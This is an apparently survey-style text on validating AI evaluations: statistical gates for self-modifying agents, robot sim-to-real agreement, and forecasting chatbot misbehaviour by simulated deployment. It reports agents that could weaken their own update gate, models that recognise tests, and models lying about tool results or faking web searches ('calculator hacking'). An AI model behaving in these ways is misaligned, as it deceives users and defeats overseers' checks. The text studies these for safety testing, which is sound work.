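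The rule can use the same validation data for every change, as long as nobody used those data to choose the larger family or the thresholds. However, the validation set must be large. For n examples, ε is proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). If the constant of proportionality is 1, a VC dimension of 100 requires about 110,000 examples to bring ε down to 3 percentage points.

The theorem is consistent with Wu and colleagues' guarantee, which needs no limit on capacity, because their gate freezes the candidate before drawing new data, so the candidate can't have adapted to that sample. Their guarantee also covers only whether the candidate beats the incumbent, not whether the agent can keep finding good models. A tester can therefore either obtain fresh data for each attempt or limit the capacity of the models the agent can adopt.

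For language-model agents, obtaining fresh data is the more practical choice. Nobody can reliably calculate the capacity of an agent that can rewrite its prompts, tools and memory together, and Wang and colleagues call this calculation a key open problem. They acknowledge that large neural networks often perform much better than such worst-case theory predicts. An agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee, but it won't necessarily fail.

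The gate also needs protection, because an agent that benefits from changes the gate rejects also benefits from weakening the gate. A second gate could control changes to the first, but it would need protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to solve this regress. For now, the simplest way to end it is to put the last gate under the control of someone other than the agent.

### Repeated "no worse than before" approvals

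Many changes, such as a faster tool or a shorter prompt, aren't meant to raise the score. For these, a gate may require only that the candidate score no more than a small margin below the incumbent. Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of requests correctly and the margin is 1 point. After ten approvals, it may be down to 85%, even though every test was correct, because each approved version becomes the baseline for the next candidate.

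Wu and colleagues report that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in medical prediction software in 2021 and called it "bio-creep". (A later section covers the legal rules on planned changes.) One remedy is to compare each candidate with a fixed version as well as with the incumbent. For safety requirements, an absolute limit is better still, because it doesn't become looser when the incumbent gets worse. For example, a rule could require improper refunds to stay below 0.1% of requests.

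Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a strict improvement, but their gate may eventually stop accepting changes. They prove that if each attempt uses at most a fixed number of win-or-lose observations, a gate of this kind will almost certainly adopt only a finite number of changes, even if improvements remain available. Feng, Emerson and Simon had already found that their methods became less able to approve good changes as the error allowance ran out. Resetting the allowance restores that ability but gives up the lifetime guarantee. A team that expects 40 attempts a year can still set a new 5% allowance each year, as long as it acknowledges that the risk over ten years could approach 40%.

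### Two gates for language-model agents

Two frameworks from 2026 adapt these ideas to agents that change their harness while the language model stays fixed. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, whose gate for harness edits builds on Wu and colleagues' method. The gate runs the current and edited versions on the same tasks, calculates a lower bound on the gain, and subtracts a correction for how much the edit might change the tasks the agent will meet. The size of the correction depends on a number the tester has to choose, and Sengupta doesn't prove that the combined method is safe. The gate can also accept small losses within a set tolerance, which could allow the same gradual decline.

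Sengupta tested SEA on 52 software repair tasks. A round took about 90 minutes with the gate and about 7 without it, so Sengupta left it off in the main experiments. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 34 tasks with the other parts of SEA and 29 in a control run without them. When Sengupta tested the gate alone, it accepted no edits, so the agent was effectively the same as in the control run. The agent still solved 36 tasks, which Sengupta attributes to chance. If chance can add seven tasks, a gain of five in a single run is weak evidence that SEA helped.

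Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, start from the observation that agents often change themselves in response to their failures, and may lose abilities they already had. (*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) gives a similar warning that changes selected by test scores can overfit or forget.) Their framework, also known as Safe Harness, measures gains on failed tasks separately from changes on tasks that the incumbent handled:

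overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

L is the contribution from failed tasks, Z is the incumbent's failure rate, and D is the average size of the change on the other tasks, in either direction. If an agent fails 20% of tasks and the candidate fixes a quarter of them, L is 0.05. If results on the other 80% change by 0.05 on average, they reduce the gain by at most 0.04, even if every change is a loss, so the overall gain is at least 0.01. The gate also subtracts an allowance for sampling error and accepts the candidate only if the result is still positive. Cai and colleagues call this rule "Two-Gate" too, but it doesn't limit capacity.

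Treating every change as a loss eventually blocks progress. An agent that succeeds on 97% of tasks can raise its success rate by at most 0.03, while a permitted change of 0.05 on the tasks it already handles could lower that rate by more than 0.03. Cai and colleagues' second rule therefore measures the actual losses, and a candidate with few losses can still pass. But smaller gains take more runs to confirm. In the worst case, the number of runs must at least double each time the largest possible gain halves.

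One gate of this kind accepted two of 288 proposed changes to an agent that solves data-science problems. In reruns on other tasks, however, about a third of the candidates appeared to meet the same target for gains and retained abilities. That share is uncertain because each set of extra tasks contained only 56 problems, but further runs confirmed that one rejected candidate was at least 5.6 points better on its set. The gate had rejected it because 48 validation tasks were too few to establish the gain.

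When a gate rejects nearly everything, the team needs to know whether the candidates are bad or the tests are too small. Cai and colleagues address this by evaluating a random sample of candidates, including rejected ones, on extra tests that weren't used to propose or approve them. If many are good, the team should add tests to the gate. If hardly any are, more tests won't help, and the team should change how the agent proposes modifications.

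## Does simulation predict what robots and vehicles do?

An update gate can get its statistics right and still install a worse version if that version does better in simulation but worse on a real robot. Li and colleagues observe that researchers rarely measure whether a system that passes in a simulator also passes on the real machine. Those who do measure it run the same systems in both settings and compare the results.

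### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a team tests three robot policies in a simulator and on a real robot, and gets these success rates:

| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 |

**Pearson correlation** measures how closely the points follow a straight line when the team plots one column against the other. If yᵢ is a policy's real score, sᵢ its simulated score, and ȳ and s̄ are the averages, then

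r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here r is 0.94, where 1 is a perfect line and 0 means no linear relation.

**Spearman correlation** is the same calculation on the ranks. The simulator swaps A and B, so the value is only 0.5.

**Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the two scores. The distances are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.20, so the error is 0.15.

**Mean maximum rank violation** (MMRV) weights each ranking mistake by the difference in real success between the two policies. For each policy, it takes the largest difference between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these values across policies. The values are 0.10 each for A and B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.067.

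Which measure matters depends on the decision. If a simulator halved every real score, the first two measures would be perfect and the MMRV would be 0. The team could safely use the simulator to choose between A and C, but its results would put A's failure rate at 60% when the true rate is 20%.

Each measure can also look good when the simulator predicts poorly. The MMRV can't exceed the largest real difference between policies, so if all the policies are within 5 percentage points of each other, it is no higher than 0.05 even when the simulator reverses their order. With only three policies, simulated and real scores that are independent and normally distributed have a Pearson correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. None of the four measures shows whether a policy fails in the same scenarios in simulation and in reality.

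### The robot that slid along walls

In an early study of this kind, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a navigation contest held in the simulator Habitat would carry over to a small wheeled robot. They arranged cardboard boxes in a room in three layouts and scanned each layout in 3D to make a copy in Habitat. They then ran nine learned navigation models over the same five routes per layout, three times each, in both the room and the copy. Of the 810 runs, the real half took 40.5 hours and the simulated half took less than a minute.

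With the contest's settings, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. On a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models changed order between simulation and the real robot.

Much of the gap arose because a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Many simulators and game engines allow this sliding because it makes control smoother for human players. The models had learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them. The scoring code measured each step as a straight line, even if the line went through a wall. The real robot's bump sensors made it stop on contact.

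Kadian and colleagues then tried Habitat with sliding on and off, at 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, to find the settings that gave the highest correlation. The best settings were no sliding and no random error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and the number of reversed pairs fell to 5. The mean absolute error between simulated and real route scores, calculated from the published averages, fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

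These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because the researchers chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same nine models. Nine models is also a small sample, so the 95% interval around 0.844 is wide, running from about 0.41 to 0.97. The explanation is more convincing than the number because sliding is a specific mechanism that the real robot lacks.

The study also shows why a simulator's validation can become outdated. Sliding would have had little effect on a test of models that avoided walls, but it became a serious error once models learned to use it. A robot that keeps learning in simulation may therefore learn to exploit a flaw that didn't affect any of the policies used to validate the simulator.

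### Why studies of robot arms disagree

Most recent studies test policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The agreement they find between simulation and the real world ranges from almost none to nearly perfect.

The weakest results come from *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026), which presents the scoring software PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5. The paper compares nine policies that appear on both the simulated and real leaderboards of the RoboDojo benchmark. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, which its researchers matched as closely as they could across a real arm and three simulators. The results were mixed.

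Several teams report much stronger agreement for learned video world models. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) started their model from the first camera images of real episodes on RoboArena, a leaderboard for real robots, and let each policy act on the images the model generated. *ProWorld* (2026), *PlayWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describe similar tests of other world models. Ranawaka and colleagues also found strong agreement, using the scenes they rebuilt from video.

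| Study | Simulated environment | Policies | Agreement with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* | RoboDojo | 9 | Spearman 0.18 to 0.58 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | SIMPLER | 5 | Spearman 0.40 |
| | VLA-Arena | 5 | Spearman 0.575 |
| | REALM | 5 | Spearman 0.70 |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Rebuilt scenes | 3 or 5 per task | Pearson 0.911 |
| *PlayWorld* | World model | Several | Pearson 0.877 |
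| *ProWorld* | World model | 12 policy–task pairs | Pearson 0.95, Spearman 0.94 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | World model | 6 | Pearson 0.983 |
| Jeon and colleagues | World model | 8 | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 |

**The spread of ability** among the tested policies explains some of the difference. On RoboDojo's real tasks, the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 17% of runs, and each of the other eight succeeded in less than 5%. The published percentages are consistent with about 170 runs each for most policies, so the policies in second and seventh place had about 8 and 3 successes. Another round of real tests could easily reverse their order. A single strong policy can also produce a high Pearson correlation by itself. For these success rates, the correlation is 0.71 with π0.5 and 0.19 without it.

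But chance doesn't explain all of the mismatch. RoboDojo's lowest rank correlation, 0.18, is for the furthest progress a policy made in each run, and the policies' real averages on this measure ranged widely, from 18% to 60%. The simulator put the right two policies at the top but ranked the other seven in nearly the reverse of their real order. Differences in the tasks may account for some of this, because the two leaderboards have only six tasks in common.

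**The kind of task** matters too. On the six shared RoboDojo tasks, the gap was smaller when the task left room for error, such as putting pens in a holder or stacking bowls. It was large when the arm had to hang a mug or insert a tube, where success depends on exact alignment and contact forces. However, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation in tests that included ropes and piles of small objects, where contact also matters.

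A simulator may also be reliable for one kind of change and useless for another. In *A Practical Recipe*, VLA-Arena had an average Spearman correlation of 0.575, but its results varied with the type of change. It ranked the five policies perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its correlation was zero when they changed the lighting, colours or sharpness of the image.

**Small samples** make all of these figures less certain. A random ranking of five policies has a 12% chance (14 of 120 possible orders) of giving a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7. *PlayWorld* used 20 real trials per policy, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time. With eight policies, a correlation of 0.970 is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation rose as they added trials.

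In *A Practical Recipe*, briefly **fine-tuning** the policies on demonstrations from REALM raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, simulation predicted less accurately which changes would hurt the policies most, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulator.

Fine-tuning also explains a disagreement about *PolaRiS* (2025), a system that turns video scans into simulated scenes. Its developers fine-tune policies on simulated data and report a much stronger correlation than earlier simulated benchmarks achieved. Ranawaka and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning and found a Pearson correlation of at most about 0.32, more than 0.59 below that of their own method.

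Fine-tuning has another drawback for safety testing, because the fine-tuned policy has different weights from the one that will control the real robot and is therefore a different system. Fine-tuning may be a good way to rank research models, but a tester who has to approve a particular set of weights would also need evidence that the original and the fine-tuned copy fail in the same situations.

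Finally, **who ran the test** seems to matter. The teams with the strongest results were testing their own simulators, while the two studies with weak or mixed results weren't introducing a simulator. In *ProWorld*'s test, two rival world models had Pearson correlations of only 0.33 and 0.67. Developers can do better without any unfairness, because they know how to set up their own system and usually train it on data from a similar robot. Jeon and colleagues, for example, trained their model on recordings from DROID, the robot setup that RoboArena uses. Their result is good evidence for that setup but weaker evidence for a different arm or camera.

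The tests also differ in how much the simulator has to predict. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* gives its world model all the actions in each run, so the model only has to predict their consequences. If those actions were recorded on the real robot, as the matched sessions suggest, the method can't replace the real run. In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses each action from the generated images, so a small error in an image can change the next action.

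### Good rankings with the wrong success rates

A world model can rank policies well and still predict the wrong success rates. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, using five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator, a version of the video generator Veo, ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved in the real trials.

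The researchers also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and then built the same scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would reduce performance most and the toys least. Across the changes, the Pearson correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. The predicted success rates were again too low.

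Other world models err in the opposite direction. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the models it compared made tasks look easier than they were, although with only three policies and five real runs per task for each. *ProWorld* gives a formula for its own error:

simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 points

A policy that succeeds in 90% of real runs would score about 84% in simulation, and one that never succeeds would still score about 10%. The score for the failing policy was 18% before the developers added failed runs to the training data. Such errors are dangerous in a safety test because they hide the most failures in the worst policies. No general correction is possible because the direction of the error differs between models.

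### Taking simulated failures to a test track

A team that has searched for failures needs to know whether a particular simulated crash would happen to a real car, which a correlation across policies can't show. The team has to rerun individual scenarios on a test track, with dummies or virtual traffic in place of people, and measure how many of the simulated failures recur and how many of the simulated passes do.

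In 2020, Fremont and colleagues compared simulation with track tests of a full-sized autonomous car. The car was more likely to repeat a simulated pass on the track than a simulated failure. Stocco and colleagues later compared a small physical car with its digital twin. Some results carried over, but important differences remained even though the twin was a close copy.

It would be easy to conclude that a simulator is safe to rely on if nearly all of its passes hold up. Suppose a car fails 50 of 1,000 simulated scenarios and passes 950. The team picks 20 of the failures and 20 of the passes at random and runs them on the track. Twelve of the failures recur, and one of the passes turns into a failure:

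| Simulated result | Scenarios | Failed on the track | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 |
| Pass | 950 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 48 |

Checking some of the simulator's passes changes the estimated real failure rate, as it does in the audit of a grader. The estimate is 7.8%, not 5%. Although 95% of the simulator's passes held up, it missed about 48 real failures and found about 30. Because only one of the 20 checked passes was a real failure, the 95% interval for the number missed is wide, from about 1 to about 240.

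Simulated failures that recur in the real world are still valuable, since each one shows a real weakness. DeepMind's researchers used their Veo simulator to generate scenes with hazards, such as a knife or a person's hand near the robot. They looked for unsafe behaviour in these scenes and reproduced examples of it on the real robot.

A simulated failure that doesn't recur in the real world needs investigation too. The real car may have started a few centimetres from its intended position, or the failure may happen only in some runs. Repeating the scenario several times in both settings helps to distinguish these explanations from a simulator error. Agreement between two simulators can't replace real-world testing, because both may have the same error.

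### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

If a simulator's errors are consistent, a tester can measure them on a small number of real runs and correct the other simulated results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes SureSim, which applies this idea using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

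The tester draws some scenarios at random from the operating distribution and runs each one both in simulation and on the real robot. These are the paired runs. The tester then runs many more scenarios in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real success = average of the many simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 real runs (80%) and in 37 of 50 simulations of the same scenarios (74%). The simulator therefore underestimates the success rate by 6 points. In 2,000 further simulated runs, the robot succeeds 70% of the time, and adding the 6 points gives a corrected estimate of 76%. This is lower than the 80% from the real runs because the 50 paired scenarios were slightly easier than average, as the drop from 74% to 70% in simulation shows.

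How much the tester gains depends on how often the two results for the same scenario agree. Here are three possibilities, all with the same success rates:

| Pairs with different results | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 50 | 3.5 points |
| 7 of 50 | 5.3 points |
| 17 of 50 | 8.3 points |
| (Real runs alone) | 5.7 points |

In the first case, the 50 pairs are as informative as about 130 real runs. In the second, the tester gains very little. In the third, the results agree about as often as unrelated results would, and adding the simulator makes the estimate worse than one based on the real runs alone.

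The tester can avoid that loss by giving the simulated results less weight when they correlate weakly with real results for the same scenarios. If c is that correlation, then with the best weight and a very large number of simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is 1 − c² times the variance from real runs alone. For the same precision, the tester needs 81% fewer real runs if c is 0.9 and 25% fewer if c is 0.5. If c is 0, the best weight is zero, and the tester needs as many real runs as without the simulator.

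This correlation is measured across scenarios for one policy, so it can be low even when the correlation across policies is very high. Suppose a robot fails in 20% of simulated runs, always on wet floors, and in 20% of real runs, always in dim light. The simulator gets the failure rate exactly right, but it can't predict which real runs will fail, so it doesn't reduce the number of real runs needed.

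The method also needs failures common enough to appear among the pairs. If a robot fails once in 1,000 runs, 50 pairs will probably contain no real failure, and the tester will have almost no information about how often the simulator misses real failures.

### Validating a simulator for one use

There is no such thing as a generally valid simulator, so the tester has to start with a particular use. For the delivery robot, the use might be to estimate how often it comes within half a metre of a person in one warehouse. A reasonable procedure is:

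1. **State the decision and choose the measure to match.** To choose between versions, use Spearman correlation and MMRV. To find faults to repair, use the share of simulated failures that recur. To estimate a failure rate, use the absolute error and the number of real failures that the simulator misses.
2. **Set the acceptable error and the range of conditions in advance.** The team might accept an error of 10 centimetres in the robot's closest distance to a person, for loads up to 50 kilograms and on dry or wet floors. Regulators may have requirements of their own, which a later section covers.
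3. **Choose systems that differ as much as the real candidates will.** If the team will be comparing versions that are 3 points apart, a simulator that can distinguish a good robot from a broken one hasn't shown that it can do the job.
4. **Draw scenarios at random from the operating distribution, and add some simulated failures and near misses.** Keep the two groups separate in the analysis.
5. **Run each scenario several times in both settings, with the same software and starting position.** Use a dummy instead of a person. Record distances and speeds as well as passes and failures, because 50 runs without a breach still provide 50 distances to compare.
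6. **Tune the simulator on some of the pairs and test it on others.** The second group should include layouts and versions of the robot that played no part in the tuning.
7. **Report the results for each condition, with intervals.** If the simulator is accurate on dry floors and wrong on wet ones, the team can use it for dry floors and test the wet ones for real.
8. **Repeat a sample of the real runs after any change to the robot, the simulator or the warehouse.** For a robot that learns in the simulator, do this after each round of learning, and look first at the scenarios in which its simulated score improved most.

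## Does simulation predict what deployed language-model agents do?

A deployed language-model agent interacts mostly with the people who write to it and the services its tools reach. Testers can check a simulation of this setting in two ways. They can use it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave and compare the forecast with the model's behavior after release, or they can replace the simulated users with real people and see whether the agent performs equally well.

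### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made forecasts for the models of their own company, OpenAI. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the incumbent. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
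2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Use a fixed grader to count how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the candidate's real conversations and compare the rates.

The requests come from real users, in their original proportions, so the tester doesn't have to guess the operating distribution. But the method simulates only one reply, so if the candidate annoys a user who stayed calm with the incumbent, the simulation omits the angry message that would have followed. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

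If an agent keeps notes, the tester should also make sure to replay only conversations that took place after the agent last changed its memory. If the agent wrote a note after an earlier conversation, it has already learned from that conversation.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as helping with violent crime or lying about what a tool had returned, with GPT-5 as the grader. It left out business accounts, programs that call the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat better than an agent that handles refunds.

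### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first was a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these in its tests before release. The second was to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

For nine kinds of prohibited content, the researchers could compare the simulation with the challenging prompts on whether the rate would rise or fall. With three releases, that made 27 predictions:

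| Size of the real change | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The simulation did clearly better than the challenging prompts on the larger changes, though there were few cases. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so they predicted no change. Testers also learn which changes were large only after release, so they can't use the 92% to judge beforehand how far to trust any one forecast. Over all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the larger changes.

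Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by predicting high rates for the common ones and low rates for the rare ones. With GPT-5.4, the real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. For that model alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

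The study's main statistical test led to the same conclusion. The simulation came closer than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. Four categories show why (rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
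| Presenting as true what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. It also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by more than half, but they became more common. In the overall score, which gives the most weight to common behaviours, this error almost exactly offset the correct forecast about tools.

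The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall by about 85%, but it tripled, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21. A team with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have confidently released a model that exceeded it.

If little changes between two versions, last month's rates are a good forecast. The simulation was more accurate than last month's rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It is therefore most useful for a candidate that differs a lot from the incumbent, although its largest error also came from a category that changed a lot.

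The forecasts were also less independent of the release than they might seem. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Later it corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. The p-value is the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large if the simulation had none:

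| Forecasts | Against the previous rate | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First set, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Second set, after release | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before the release didn't clearly beat either simpler method. Williams and colleagues report all this themselves and warn against treating the final advantage over challenging prompts as confirmed. Still, OpenAI employees tested the company's models on its private data with its own grader, so outsiders can't repeat the main test.

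### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because users' requests have changed or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it rewrite replies in its own conversations. This gave them three rates to compare. Here they are with invented numbers:

| Replies by GPT-5.4 | Rate per 100,000 |
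|---|---|
| Simulated, in GPT-5.2's old conversations (the forecast) | 10 |
| Simulated, in GPT-5.4's own conversations | 12 |
| Real | 36 |

The first two rates differ only in the conversations, so the change in requests accounts for a factor of 1.2. The last two come from the same model and period, so the remaining factor of 3 must come from the environment. Together they make the forecast 3.6 times too low. One error can also raise a forecast while the other lowers it, in which case the forecast may be right by luck.

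In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging for testers, who can repair an environment but can't collect next month's requests. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was in the software that generated the simulated replies, which differed from the software that served real users. They have since fixed this, but the study has no chat forecasts from after the repair to show how much it helped.

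Users' requests matter too. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models, so using only the most recent conversations might improve a forecast. But OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour later found it in simulated conversations. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it concerns one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. It concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the search detects anything that appears at least ten times. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear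 in a simulation of 1 million, so rare failures still require methods for estimating rare events.

### Can a model tell the simulation from real use?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and a later section covers how this biases results. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each one came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. It usually recognised tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real transcripts it mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

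The simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones. The copy's rate of suspicion and two measures taken from the model's written reasoning were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real traffic. One of those two measures was how often GPT-5.2 wrote that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It wrote this in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations in two groups of traditional alignment tests.

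This experiment was easier than a real forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations. A new model has to continue a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect that those replies don't sound like its own.

### Simulating the tools

A tester can regenerate a chat reply from the text of the conversation alone. An agent's next step, however, may be a command whose result depends on hundreds of files as they were during the original session. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would solve this problem, but the model could then do the damage that testers are trying to predict.

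Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 play the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4, and had the newer GPT-5.5 take over from a point in each session. The tool simulator could draw on four aids:

- the original session, so that a repeated command got the same result, including any connection failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could actually run commands
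- a searchable collection of tool calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

They then showed another copy of GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The second figure shows that the judge couldn't distinguish the two, but a better judge might. The judge and the simulator were the same model, and the team had spent eight rounds improving the instructions of both. Even convincing sessions can give the wrong failure rate. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones, but the study doesn't compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what GPT-5.5 later did. The first of the aids helps least when the new model does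 something the old one never tried, which is when a new kind of failure is most likely.

### Forecasts by outsiders

Outside auditors seldom have access to a company's conversations with users, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older versions of ChatGPT. They had each of three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use such forecasts to choose which failures to examine first, but they are too rough for deciding whether a model meets a limit. The WildChat tests covered only OpenAI's models, and the dataset may suit those models unusually well because its conversations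 came from ChatGPT.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Many tests of customer-service agents have no past conversations to replay, so a language model plays the customer. Two studies from 2026 replaced that model on τ-bench with paid volunteers, who played the customer from written instructions.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play customers, together covering all 165 airline and retail tasks with three conversations per task. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated customers, each played by a different language model. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. Seshadri and colleagues used 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. They picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks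 it had completed in all five. Their participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did four tasks.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Agent's success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

The 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, so the typical gap is smaller than 14 points, but most general-purpose models still made the agent look better than real participants did. The exceptions were four models trained specifically to imitate people, with which the agent did worse than with real participants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions for the role, not to greater realism.

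Simulated customers were easier to serve because they were patient, polite and forthcoming. With GPT-4o as the customer:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, got an error, tried again in another form, and later couldn't say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the details in a full sentence, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. An agent that handles fragments and missing details badly would pass the test with GPT-4o but fail with the person.

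The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent was responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually responsible, for example by misunderstanding something or doing only part of the task. A team with only the simulated results would work on the agent's mistakes in carrying out requests, when having the agent confirm what the customer wants might help more.

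Both studies rely on τ-bench's automatic scoring of the database and replies. People in Zhou and colleagues' study judged that 70.6% of the runs it marked as failures had succeeded. Customers can't see the database, so some of these people may have missed real mistakes. Even so, the 63.6% figure is a poor guide to how many customers would be satisfied.

### An average that hides larger errors

In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent's success rates with US participants and with simulated customers differed by only about 5 percentage points, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On tasks that always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks that succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The average absolute gap across the six levels of simulated success, which they call the calibration error, was 15.1 points.

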